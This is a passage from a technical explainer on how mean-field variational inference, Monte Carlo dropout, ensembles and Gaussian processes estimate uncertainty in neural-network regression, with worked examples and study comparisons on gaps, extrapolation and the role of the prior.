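Applying dropout to the inputs as well removes the convexity but restricts networks of any depth in another way. With one input variable and dropout probability p, some passes drop that variable, so their predictions don't depend on it. As a result, if the standard deviation is below ε at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). For ε = 0.1 and p = 0.1 this limit is 0.89, so the network cannot predict −1 at one point and 1 at another with a standard deviation below 0.1 at both.

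### Two clusters and the space between them

Exact Bayesian regression with a straight line also has a convex variance, so convexity is not a fault in itself. To see what exact inference gives in a network, Foong and colleagues trained one with 50 ReLU units on two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space. They compared the approximations with 250,000 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the infinite-width Gaussian process.

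The two reference methods gave almost identical bands, which were much wider between the clusters of data than within them. The bands from mean-field inference and dropout were no wider between the clusters than at the data. All the methods except the Gaussian process used the same network, so the approximations caused this underestimate of uncertainty.

Foong and colleagues narrowed down the cause in the earlier paper on "in-between" uncertainty. They fixed the incoming weights of a ReLU network and computed the exact Gaussian posterior over the outgoing weights, including their correlations. The band widened in the gap, but it stopped doing so when they made the outgoing weights independent.

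That paper also tested gaps in real data. For each input variable, the researchers sorted the data by that variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On seven of nine data sets, mean-field inference did about as well as the linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and includes all the correlations between them. Mean-field inference failed badly on the other two. For a data set on ship propulsion, the average negative log-likelihood of a mean-field tanh network rose from −5.8 on random splits to 385 on the gap splits, while that of the Laplace approximation rose from −6.4 to 16. An ordinary network with no weight uncertainty scored 260 on the gap splits, better than the mean-field network.

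The later paper used the same ship data to test whether the uncertainty helps choose new data. Each model started with 5 labelled points and then added 50 more, each time taking the point with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the root mean squared error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer, chosen by uncertainty | One hidden layer, random choice | Four hidden layers, chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers, random choice |
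|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, both approximations did far worse than choosing points at random. Mean-field inference selected too many points from clusters far from the origin and none from the clusters nearest to it, as the theorem suggests. Dropout repeatedly selected points close to ones it already had, because its uncertainty there did not fall.

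Researchers still use the two-cluster test to judge inference methods. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) applies it to tanh networks and keeps the noise small, so that most of the band comes from uncertainty about the weights.

### Does a second hidden layer help?

In principle, it does. Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers of ReLU units, both families can match any continuous mean g(x) and any continuous variance h(x) as closely as desired on a bounded region. The mean-field construction needs only two units in the second layer:

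f(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + b.

The first layer has almost no randomness and makes a₁(x) equal to g(x) minus the minimum of g, and a₂(x) equal to √h(x). The constant b adds the minimum back. The weight w₁ is almost exactly 1, while w₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the second unit adds h(x) to the variance without changing the mean. For dropout, the construction uses two copies of the second unit with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel unless dropout switches off exactly one copy.

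The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input. In the mean-field construction, every sampled function is g(x) + w₂√h(x), so the functions differ from the mean only by a multiple of √h(x). Functions sampled from an exact posterior would normally vary much more in shape.

In *Liberty or Depth* (2020), Farquhar, Smith and Gal argue more broadly that deep networks do not need complex approximations to the weight posterior. Their evidence includes image classification benchmarks and comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of the weights. Foong and colleagues compared predictions instead, and found that training usually missed the flexible solutions.

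They divided the infinite-width Gaussian process's standard deviation by each approximation's at 300 inputs along the line through the two clusters. Between the clusters, both approximations' error bars were often ten times too narrow. At the clusters, the error bars were somewhat too wide, which matches the result Odgers and colleagues proved for linear regression. Adding layers, up to ten, did not remove the pattern. A prior with smaller weights reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but made the error bars at the clusters even wider.

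To test whether poor optimisation explained this, Foong and colleagues first fitted networks with two hidden layers directly to the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, including the bulge in the gap. They then replaced this target with the ordinary training objective in steps of a tenth, and trained for another 100,000 iterations on that objective alone. The bulge disappeared, so the objective seems to be at least partly responsible, perhaps because weights that produce the bulge are far from the prior and incur a large penalty.

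Deep networks sometimes show more uncertainty in gaps in the data. In *Uncertainty Quality*, the error band of a dropout network with five layers of ReLU units widened in the missing segments of a solar irradiance record, but it was still much too narrow compared with that of a Gaussian process.

### Exact inference follows the architecture too

Better inference would recover the uncertainty that a given network implies, but that uncertainty depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning fitted several architectures to the same 20 points, drawn from two round clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They used regression with Gaussian noise so that inference in the infinite-width networks would be exact. All of them fitted the data well, but their uncertainty maps looked very different.

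With ReLU units, the uncertainty did not closely follow the positions of the data and was low in some regions without data. With cosine units, it was low only near the clusters, as with a squared-exponential kernel. The two behave alike because the kernel of a wide cosine network is a squared-exponential term plus a constant and a term that quickly vanishes away from the origin.

The third architecture used radial basis units, which respond only to inputs near their own centres. Its uncertainty rose around the clusters and then fell towards the edges of the map. The centres have a Gaussian prior around the origin, so few units are active far out and all the functions end at the same constant. Error bars can therefore narrow with distance even under exact inference. In the two-point example, suppose the units have a width of 1, their centres have a standard deviation of 1, and there is no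 added constant. If the prior standard deviation at x = 0 is 1, the exact standard deviation is 0.25 at x = 2, 0.19 at x = 3 and practically zero at x = 30.

Radial basis units also behave differently in gaps. In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues mention a published mean-field network whose error bars did widen between clusters, and they attribute this to its radial basis units. Changing one such unit alters the function only near that unit, so other weights do not have to compensate.

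D'Angelo and Henning also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite versions of all three architectures, and the maps already resembled the infinite-width ones at moderate widths. On a harder data set of two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or the space between the rings. The extra uncertainty that exact inference gives a ReLU network in a gap can thus be too small to be useful. In the two-point example, it was about half that of the squared-exponential kernel.

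The prior on the weights also affects the error bars. D'Angelo and Henning fitted one network twice with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with and without scaling the prior variances to the layer width. Both versions fitted the data, but their error bars differed greatly outside the training range. The effect grows with depth. Foong and colleagues calculate that a standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, even for data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

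These differences between kernels are clearest with one or two inputs. D'Angelo and Henning also trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of handwritten digits, then measured how often an unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a familiar one. For pictures of clothing, the score was 0.995 with a one-layer ReLU kernel and between 0.893 and 0.990 with squared-exponential kernels of different length scales. For other digits, it was 0.884 with the ReLU kernel and between 0.849 and 0.892 with the squared-exponential kernels. The squared-exponential kernel lost its advantage because it depends on straight-line distance between images, and some unfamiliar images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were.

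## How do the methods compare when fitted to the same data?

The simplest comparison fits every method to the same points and plots the bands together. Djupskås and colleagues did this in December 2025 with the curve

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are random draws from N(0, 1). They used 15, 50 or 150 training points, left a gap between −0.5 and 0.5, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. They fitted three models:

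- a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, each switched off with probability 0.15
- a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, with settings chosen to suit the data
- a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of tanh units and weights sampled by a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

With more training points, all three means came closer to the true curve, even in the gap. The Gaussian process and Bayesian network bands widened in the gap and past the outer points, while the dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere. More noise widened the dropout band by about the same amount at every input. In a test with two inputs, the training points surrounded an empty disc. The dropout network's variance was again no higher inside the disc than outside it, although its errors inside were large.

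This experiment gives little information about variational inference, because sampling gets much closer to the exact posterior than a mean-field approximation does. The networks also used different activation functions, ReLU for dropout and tanh for the Bayesian network, but this does not explain why the dropout band was flatter. Outside the training range, ReLU bands keep growing with distance while tanh bands level off, so the dropout band should have grown more.

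This may be partly because the test stops close to the training data. The paper gives the training regions as −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and all inputs lie between −1.3 and 1.3, so the extrapolation seems to cover only 0.3 on each side. In the earlier example with equal ReLU units, the dropout band is only 30% wider at x = 1.3 than at x = 1, but three times as wide at x = 3.

### The effect of the random seed

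Djupskås and colleagues also trained the dropout network with 100 random seeds, which set its starting weights. The mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156. The four seeds they list separately had errors from 0.14 to 0.33, all below that average. The band kept its flat shape as the curve's position changed from seed to seed.

Pooling the predictions from several seeds widened the band in the gap and outside the data. The law of total variance explains this. Suppose every network has a dropout standard deviation of 0.1 at all inputs, and the standard deviation of the means across networks is 0.02 at the data and 0.4 in the gap. The pooled standard deviation is then √(0.01 + 0.0004) = 0.10 at the data and √(0.01 + 0.16) = 0.41 in the gap. Nearly all the widening comes from differences between networks, as in an ensemble. Training the networks without dropout made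 the pooled band look even more like the Bayesian ones.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) points out that predictions from one dropout network tend to be correlated, which limits the variety of curves. Variational methods have a similar limitation. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they usually settle around one peak of the posterior and miss the uncertainty that comes from very different solutions. Networks trained from different seeds can end up at different peaks.

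### Inside the training range

In *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal tested the methods on the 5,000 noisy points from the earlier dropout experiments and gave each method the correct noise level. In networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each, both independent Gaussians over the weights and a mixture of two Gaussians underfitted the data compared with dropout, but neither did with 128 units per layer.

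This is the width effect described earlier for mean-field inference. The wide network has about 3.1 million weights between its hidden layers, or 630 per training point, and the narrow one has about 10 per point. Dropout avoids the effect because its penalty for certainty is constant. Gal trained the Gaussian versions for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) as the dropout networks, so shorter training does not explain their underfitting. The evidence is a set of plots without scores.

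Antorán and colleagues tested how learning a noise level for each input affects Bayesian methods. They fitted networks with one layer of 200 ReLU units to two data sets drawn from Gaussian processes. In the first, the noise had a constant standard deviation of 0.3, and each network learned a single noise level. The Bayesian methods, including Bayes by Backprop and dropout, gave plausible uncertainties. In the second, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 · |x + 2|, which is zero at x = −2 and 1.8 at x = 4, and the networks used a second output to learn it. The same methods then underestimated model uncertainty. Adding a noise output therefore supplies the noise term in the total variance, but it can make the estimate of model uncertainty worse.

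*Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) reports a related problem in networks that output a mean and a variance and were trained with Bayes by Backprop, as ensembles, or with DropConnect, a relative of dropout that switches off single weights instead of units. On synthetic data with known noise, the sampled networks sometimes gave nearly the same wrong mean and overestimated the noise. This follows from the formula for the best variance, which includes the squared error of the network's mean. If all the networks make the same error, their means are identical, so the model uncertainty is zero and the error counts as data uncertainty.

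On records from a real wind turbine, increasing the share of training data used from 10% to 100% more than doubled the ensemble's average estimate of data uncertainty, even though the predictions became more accurate. This may be because a network memorises a small data set more easily, and its estimated variance collapses on the points it has memorised.

A larger training set may not visibly reduce dropout's uncertainty. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several methods on a sine curve with training inputs between −4 and 4 and noise that grows from almost nothing to about 0.15. The uncertainty of most methods fell as the training set grew, but dropout and DropConnect gave about the same uncertainty at every size. In a classification test, the uncertainty of both did fall with more data. The regression result agrees with the earlier objection of Osband and colleagues.

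### How much a single run can mislead

Few of these comparisons include a single output-distribution network, but *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) does. It compares such a network with an ensemble of five, a dropout network and Bayes by Backprop on one synthetic and five other regression data sets. All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The training sets ranged from 10 to 2,000 points, with 50 repetitions at each size. The test points came from the same data sets, so this is an in-sample comparison.

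The study scored each method with the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole predictive distribution, as negative log-likelihood does, but rises only in proportion to the size of a large error. The study also measured how much the score varied between repetitions. For dropout, and usually for Bayes by Backprop, this variation shrank smoothly as the training set grew. For the output-distribution network and the ensemble, it peaked at intermediate training-set sizes on several data sets.

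For the output-distribution network, the typical gap between one run's score and the average peaked at 94% on the Seoul bicycle-hire data, with 100 training points. Only 6% of runs there came within 10% of the average. On the simulated robot-arm data, the gap peaked at 40%, with 500 points. Dropout's typical gap stayed below 20% on the bicycle data and below 10% on the robot data. A few Bayes by Backprop runs diverged on the protein data.

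More random restarts and longer training helped only partly, but β-NLL, the reweighted loss described earlier, made the variation fall steadily as training size grew on all three data sets where Zhan and colleagues tried it. This suggests that the ordinary loss contributes to the problem. None of the four methods had a peak on the synthetic data set, so well-behaved synthetic data can hide the problem. Steady scores also don't show that a method is good, since it can give the same poor error bars every time.

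### Beyond the edges and in gaps

In *Bayesian Neural Networks With Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization*, Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2020) drew curves from a Gaussian process. They trained networks on 100 points between −1 and 1, the same range as in the worked examples, and tested them on 100 points outside it. An ordinary network and a dropout network were both too confident outside the training range. Bayes by Backprop was the least confident of the methods, but its uncertainty band did not widen there.

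A wide band at x = 3 therefore does not by itself show that a method distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The settings suggest two possible causes. First, the prior on the weights was broad, N(0, 10), while the spreads of the weights started between about 0.00005 and 0.0025. The variational method's KL penalty pushes these spreads up towards the prior, which can widen the band at the data as well as outside. Second, the researchers trained for only 100 epochs, which may have been too few for the spreads to settle. Their own method replaces the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the prior, and they report that only this method gave reasonable bands outside the training range. They show this in plots but do not score the width of the bands.

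*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) fitted networks to six points from y = x sin(5x), at x = −0.8, −0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Having so few points makes the gaps between them easier to study. The networks had one layer of 100 units and used either a sigmoid or a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of a zero slope for negative inputs. A Gaussian process and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provided the reference uncertainty bands. Mean-field inference and dropout both represented the uncertainty between the points poorly, as they did in the two-cluster test of Foong and colleagues.

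No amount of training could have fixed this for dropout with the leaky ReLU, because the square of a leaky ReLU is convex and so the proof that rules out a bulge in a gap still applies. The dropout band also has a minimum width at the data. With 100 units and a dropout probability of 0.4, a network that predicts the outcome of −0.61 at the two end points has a dropout standard deviation of at least 0.05, unless its output layer adds a constant. This minimum is larger than the noise standard deviation of 0.032, whereas in exact Gaussian process regression the uncertainty about the curve at a training point is always smaller than the noise.

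Pearce and colleagues proposed a different kind of ensemble, which matched the reference bands closely. Usually, weight decay pulls the weights of every network towards zero. In an anchored ensemble, each network's weights are instead pulled towards their own random draw from the prior. The two-weight example from the discussion of mean-field inference shows the effect. With many networks, their formula for the ensemble's covariance gives these standard deviations:

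| | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.039 | 1.42 |
| Mean-field | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.001 | 1.41 |
| Ensemble with ordinary weight decay | 0 | 0 |

The data do not constrain the difference between the two weights, so each network keeps the difference it drew from the prior. This makes the band at x = 3 almost exactly right. At x = 1 the band is far too narrow, although observation noise of 0.1 would hide this in a plot. With ordinary weight decay, this model has a single best solution, and all the networks reach it.

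### Ten methods and a misleading score

Yao and colleagues compared ten inference methods against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. On their first curve, a cubic with a gap in the data, one approximation had a much narrower uncertainty band than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but a better negative log-likelihood.

The test outcomes probably contained no noise, which may be a further reason for this result. If they had included the noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect forecast would have averaged about 0.73. The approximation scored 0.25, close to the 0.23 that a perfect forecast would get if the outcomes lay exactly on the curve. The lack of noise would also explain why the 95% intervals of all eleven methods contained every outcome, which made coverage useless for ranking them.

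Average interval width was nearly as uninformative. Yao and colleagues describe the band from Bayes by Backprop as too narrow, yet its intervals averaged 3.24, slightly wider than the 3.09 from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This can happen if the band was too narrow in the gap and too wide at the data, as in the two-weight example. Dropout's intervals averaged 2.12, while noise alone would give a width of 1.96.

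The second curve was −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), with noise of standard deviation 0.2. Yao and colleagues chose it so that the prior suited the data and the reference method was fairly well calibrated. They used 80 training points between 2 and 6 on either side of zero, only two between −2 and 2, and test points spread evenly from −6 to 6.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
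|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.85 | 1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | 41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Dropout | 1.45 | 5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Ensemble of 500 networks | 0.90 | 6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Black-box α-divergence | 1.86 | 5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |

Bayes by Backprop did badly even in the well-sampled regions. About a third of the test points lay in the sparse middle. Even if it missed all of those, its overall coverage of 46% means it covered at most about 69% of the rest. The same calculation gives at most 90% for dropout. The average widths of these two methods were close to that of the reference, so much of their low coverage came from wrong means and from bands that were wide in the wrong places.

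The last row shows a variational method that uses a different measure of distance from the posterior. It had a better negative log-likelihood than the ensemble, although its error was twice as large and its intervals were more than four times as wide. Because this score penalizes overconfidence more than excess width, a method with very wide intervals can score better than one with a much more accurate curve.

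### A test in which dropout does widen

In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) found that the band widened outside the training range, which seems to contradict the flat bands of Djupskås and colleagues. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on a sine curve, with inputs between 0 and 20 and noise of standard deviation 0.3. They applied dropout only before the last layer, with probability 0.1.

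Their explanation is that training adjusts the network to offset the dropout noise at the training inputs, while nothing limits the variance at other inputs. The first part is correct, since the dropout loss penalises the spread at every training point. But the lack of a limit elsewhere does not by itself make the variance rise.

The rise probably comes from the activation function. With dropout only before the last layer, the one-layer variance formula still holds exactly, but the contributions come from the third hidden layer. The units are probably ReLUs. If so, each contribution is a straight line beyond the network's last kink, and the band eventually widens with distance unless all the lines are flat.

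### Why the results disagree

The dropout tests differ in several settings at once. The fourth column below gives the smallest possible dropout standard deviation where the network predicts 1, calculated with the earlier formula √(p / ((1 − p)K)), which assumes that the output layer adds no constant.

| Test | Hidden layers | Dropout probability p | Minimum spread | Dropout band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
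| *Uncertainty Quality*, 5,000 points | 4 × 1,024 ReLU | 0.5 | 0.031 | widens far from the data |
| Postels and colleagues | 3 × 100, probably ReLU | 0.1, before the last layer only | 0.033 | widens outside |
| Djupskås and colleagues | 2 × 32 ReLU | 0.15 | 0.074 | nearly constant |
| Pearce and colleagues | 1 × 100 leaky ReLU or sigmoid | 0.4 | 0.082 | poor between points |
| Yao and colleagues, second curve | 1 × 50 ReLU | 0.01 | 0.014 | too narrow where data are sparse |

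Much of the disagreement arises because the papers looked at different questions. Postels and colleagues looked at whether the uncertainty band grows outside the training range, while Pearce and colleagues and Yao and colleagues looked at whether it matches a more exact method in gaps between training data. Both findings can be true of the same network, because a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can widen its band outside the training range but provably cannot match the more exact method in a gap.

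As in Gal's tests described earlier, uncertainty bands from ReLU networks keep widening far from the data, while those from tanh networks do not. The width of a ReLU band also depends on distance, so it can be nearly flat just past the edge of the data and very wide further out.

Dropout applied just before the last layer varies only how the network combines its final set of curves. In earlier layers, it also changes the curves themselves, which adds spread to the predictions near the training data. This can make the uncertainty band look flatter, because readers compare its width outside the training range with its width inside. None of these studies varied the placement alone, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

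Before any of the networks is fitted to data, the largest minimum spread in the table is almost six times the smallest. Adding units narrows the dropout band at a fixed p but widens the mean-field band at the data points, so a comparison at 50 units can rank the two methods differently from one at 1,000.

Yao and colleagues used the same prior for both of their curves. It allowed much more variation than the first curve, a cubic, needed, so even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave unnecessarily wide bands and overconfident approximations looked good. On the second curve, where the prior suited the data, similarly overconfident approximations did poorly. For dropout, weight decay plays the role of the prior, and its strength also varied between the studies.

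### The three methods side by side

The table applies to standard versions of each method, without pseudo-inputs or other additions that fix the uncertainty outside the data. Most of the comparisons above leave out output-distribution networks, so the evidence on how they behave outside the training range comes mainly from the earlier studies by Detlefsen, Malinin and their colleagues.

| Method | What it estimates | Typical in-sample fault | Typical out-of-sample behaviour | Main evidence |
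|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-distribution network | noise variance at each input, with no model uncertainty | noise too low on memorised points and too high where the mean is poor; scores can vary greatly between runs | the variance may rise, stay level or fall, depending on how the network happens to extrapolate | the loss function; toy data and photographs; Zhan and colleagues for variation in-sample |
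| Mean-field variational inference | spread of the means when weights vary independently | band too wide at the data; underfitting in wide networks | grows with distance in ReLU networks and levels off with tanh; usually too narrow in gaps | proofs for linear and one-layer models; comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
| Monte Carlo dropout | spread of the means when random units are off | width depends on the dropout probability and number of units, and often hardly at all on the amount of data | grows with distance in ReLU networks, though it can look flat near the edge; levels off with tanh; usually too narrow in gaps | the one-layer formula and convexity proof; small regression tests that differ in their settings |

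## Is there a correct amount of uncertainty outside the training range?

Many of the tests above evaluate an error band by comparing it with one from a more exact method. But exact methods also give different results. In the example with two training points, exact inference at x = 30 gives a standard deviation of 15 with the ReLU kernel and 0.74 with the error-function kernel, although both fit the data. Calling a band too narrow at x = 3 requires some idea of how wide it should be, and training points between −1 and 1 cannot provide that on their own.

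### A term that vanishes at every training input

Take any model f of the training data and add one term:

g(x) = f(x) + c · max(0, |x| − 1)

The coefficient c has the prior N(0, s²), where the modeler chooses s. The new term is zero inside the training range, so the likelihood of the training outcomes does not depend on c. The posterior for c is therefore the same as its prior. The marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior and which modelers often use to choose between priors, is the same for every s. At x = 3 the term equals 2c, so its standard deviation there is 2s.

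| s | Added standard deviation at x = 1 | Added standard deviation at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

A million more training points from the same range would determine f very precisely, but this table would not change.

Smoother terms have the same effect as the one with a kink at the edge, so assuming that real curves are smooth doesn't determine their values outside the range. A term that is zero inside the range and exp(−1/(|x| − 1)) outside it has no kink, even in its derivatives, and still reaches 0.61 at x = 3. Restricting the model to polynomials doesn't determine those values either, once the observations contain noise. The polynomial (x/3)⁴⁰ equals 1 at x = 3 but stays below 10⁻¹⁹ throughout the training range, so even with a coefficient of 100 it would be too small to measure there.

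The exact answers in earlier sections depend on the prior in the same way. In the two-weight example, the exact standard deviation at x = 3 was 1.42, nearly all of it from the prior on the difference between the weights. Doubling the prior standard deviation of both weights raises it to 2.83 but leaves the standard deviation at x = 1 unchanged at 0.039.

D'Angelo and Henning found this sensitivity in a real network by fitting it with and without scaling the prior variances to the layer width. In the two-point example, removing the scaling from a network with 100 ReLU units multiplies the prior variance of its output weights by 100. If the network behaves like a Gaussian process, its standard deviation stays at 0.10 at x = 1 but rises from 1.01 to about 8.8 at x = 3.

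These two priors also differ inside the training range, so their marginal likelihoods differ. But choosing the prior with the higher marginal likelihood doesn't determine the width of the band at x = 3, because adding the vanishing term to that prior changes the width without changing the marginal likelihood.

### Is it still model uncertainty?

Model uncertainty is supposed to be the part of total uncertainty that more data could reduce. One observation at x = 3 would greatly reduce the uncertainty about c, but observations between −1 and 1 would not, however many there were. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* defines epistemic uncertainty as the variation among functions that the training data and an assumed model structure allow. Under that definition, an estimate of its amount is incomplete unless it also states the assumed structure.

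D'Angelo and Henning question whether "epistemic" is the right word for uncertainty in a region where the data-generating process never produces inputs. Data uncertainty is even harder to define there. For example, a user can give a digit classifier a picture of a shirt, but there is no true distribution over digits for shirts.

A different approach is to measure the worst case instead of a standard deviation. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) adapts a definition from Shen and Meinshausen. Among all the models in a class that are perfect on the training inputs, it takes the worst performance at inputs up to a distance δ away. The result never decreases as δ grows, because a larger distance includes all the nearer inputs.

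The worst possible error also depends on the class of candidate functions. Suppose we know that f(x) = x throughout the training range, which ends at x = 1. If all candidates are straight lines, the worst error at x = 3 is zero. If the only restriction is that the slope stays between −1 and 1, f(3) can be anywhere from −1 to 3, so a model that fits the training range perfectly can be wrong by 4. If the slope is unrestricted, the error can be arbitrarily large.

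### The choice of test curve picks the winner

A synthetic benchmark doesn't avoid the problem, because its designer knows the true curve at x = 3 only because they chose it. This example adds the vanishing term to the straight-line model from the section on variational inference, which predicts 3 at x = 3 with a total standard deviation of 0.153. The table gives the negative log-likelihood at x = 3 for three true curves that all equal x inside the training range.

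| True curve beyond x = 1 | True value at x = 3 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues straight | 3 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| becomes flat | 1 | 84.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| climbs with a slope of 11 | 23 | 8,519 | 51.3 | 4.4 |

Each value of s is best for one of the curves, and the training points can't be used to tell which curve is correct. By the earlier formula for output-distribution networks, the best total variance at an input is the squared error there, so the choice of curve outside the training range determines which band scores best. Wide bands do better on a cubic because it soon departs from most extrapolations, while a sine wave stays between −1 and 1 and so suits bands that level off.

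*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* reports the same pattern in a comparison of trained models. All the methods reproduced the target curve with similar accuracy and similar uncertainty bands inside the training interval, but their bands differed visibly outside it. The paper concludes that uncertainty estimates there also depend on the assumptions used to extend the model beyond the data.

The same paper covers conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from a model's errors on held-out points. In its simplest form, if 95% of the held-out errors are below 0.2, every interval extends 0.2 to either side of the prediction. These intervals are guaranteed to contain 95% of new outcomes only if the new points come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the held-out points all lie between −1 and 1, the interval at x = 3 still extends 0.2 to either side, whatever the curve's shape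 there.

### When confidence far from the data is justified

Near-zero uncertainty at x = 3 can also be correct. D'Angelo and Henning show this with a thought experiment in which only two curves are possible and they differ at every input. If the curves are x and x + 1, with equal prior probability and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a single outcome exactly on the first curve reduces the probability of the second to about 2 × 10⁻²². Almost no model uncertainty then remains at any input, including x = 3 and x = 3,000.

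Uncertainty rises outside the training range only if the functions that remain plausible after training give different predictions there. A neural network can represent many functions, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that this flexibility alone does not guarantee that the plausible ones will differ there.

Their second example is closer to real modelling. They drew 35 training points from a noisy sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5, about two full periods. They fitted one Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, whose functions repeat exactly. Outside the data, the uncertainty band widens to the prior level with the squared-exponential kernel but stays narrow with the periodic one.

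The periodic band stays narrow because this kernel treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as the same input. For example, x = 100 is 15 periods from x = 5.75, which lies among the training points, so the standard deviation is the same at both inputs.

| Kernel | Log marginal likelihood (higher is better) | Mean squared test error | Uncertainty outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | −23.5 | 0.014 | stays low |
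| Squared-exponential | −27.6 | 0.029 | rises to the prior level |

The kernel that stayed confident outside the data was therefore better on both measures. D'Angelo and Henning see this as an example of a general trade-off. Knowledge about the problem improves predictions by narrowing the set of plausible functions, but high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs requires a wide set. They support the argument with a PAC-Bayes bound, a mathematical limit on the error on new data. The bound is tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior, so it also favours a prior that already contains the right knowledge.

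The log marginal likelihoods differ by 4.1, so the data are about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior. However, this is evidence only about the curve between 0 and 12.5. The test errors probably also come from that interval, because the squared-exponential model returns to zero far outside it and would have a mean squared error of about 0.5 there. A prior over curves that repeat up to x = 12.5 and then vary without repeating would have the same marginal likelihood and test error as the periodic one. Being confident about the curve at x = 100 therefore also requires believing that it keeps repeating.

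People hold beliefs like this for good reasons. Tide tables are useful long in advance because the motions of the Moon and Sun are regular. But a periodic kernel with a fixed period treats the period as certain, so the band doesn't reflect any error in it. If the assumed period were 1% too long, the predicted wave would be about 15% of a cycle out of step by x = 100, which can produce an error of 0.9 on a wave of height 1.

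Distance alone is a poor guide to uncertainty in classification as well. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that strong prior knowledge can justify very little epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and that two equally distant inputs may deserve different amounts. Suppose a classifier learns whether water is frozen from measurements between −10 and 10 °C at normal pressure. Its prediction should be more certain at −100 °C than at any training temperature near zero. A large change in pressure should make it less certain, because the melting point depends on pressure and the training data don't show how.

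Suppose a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 9 receives a handwritten letter B. Some methods train a network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes on unfamiliar inputs, which would give each digit 10%. But a B looks a lot like an 8 and nothing like a 2. If the writer meant an 8, the even spread has a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, compared with 0.22 for a forecast that puts 80% on 8.

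If the question is whether the picture shows a digit at all, the even spread is a useful warning and the confident 8 is misleading. A single set of ten probabilities isn't enough to answer both questions, because they always add up to 1 over the digits. A classifier could instead report the most likely digit and a separate probability that the picture isn't a digit. Regression is similarly ambiguous, since a wide band at x = 3 could mean either that a wide range of values is plausible or that the model may not apply there.

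### What a stated prior settles

Once someone has stated a prior, Bayesian inference determines a single answer, even with the vanishing term. For someone who believes that c comes from N(0, 1), the added standard deviation at x = 3 is exactly 2, so 0 and 20 are both wrong.

This separates calculation errors from disagreements about assumptions. In the two-weight example, mean-field inference gave a width of 0.23 at x = 3, where the exact posterior gave 1.42. Given the model and the N(0, 1) priors, 0.23 is wrong. Whether 1.42 is a sensible width depends on how sharply one expects the curve to bend after x = 1. The tests that found mean-field and dropout bands too narrow in gaps are still informative, because they compared the approximations with exact or nearly exact results for a given prior.

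D'Angelo and Henning warn about studies that rank approximations by testing them on unfamiliar inputs. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do on such a test, a good score does not show that an approximation is close to it. The approximation may have done well because it differs from the posterior.

Few people choose a prior on the weights because they believe what it implies at x = 3. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) object in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that the usual independent Gaussian prior on weights is informative about neither the functions nor the data. A user can check what a prior implies by drawing random weights from it and plotting the resulting curves before training. For the deep network described earlier, whose prior standard deviation was about 1,000 at the origin, such a plot would have shown that the prior was unreasonable for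 data with a standard deviation of 1.

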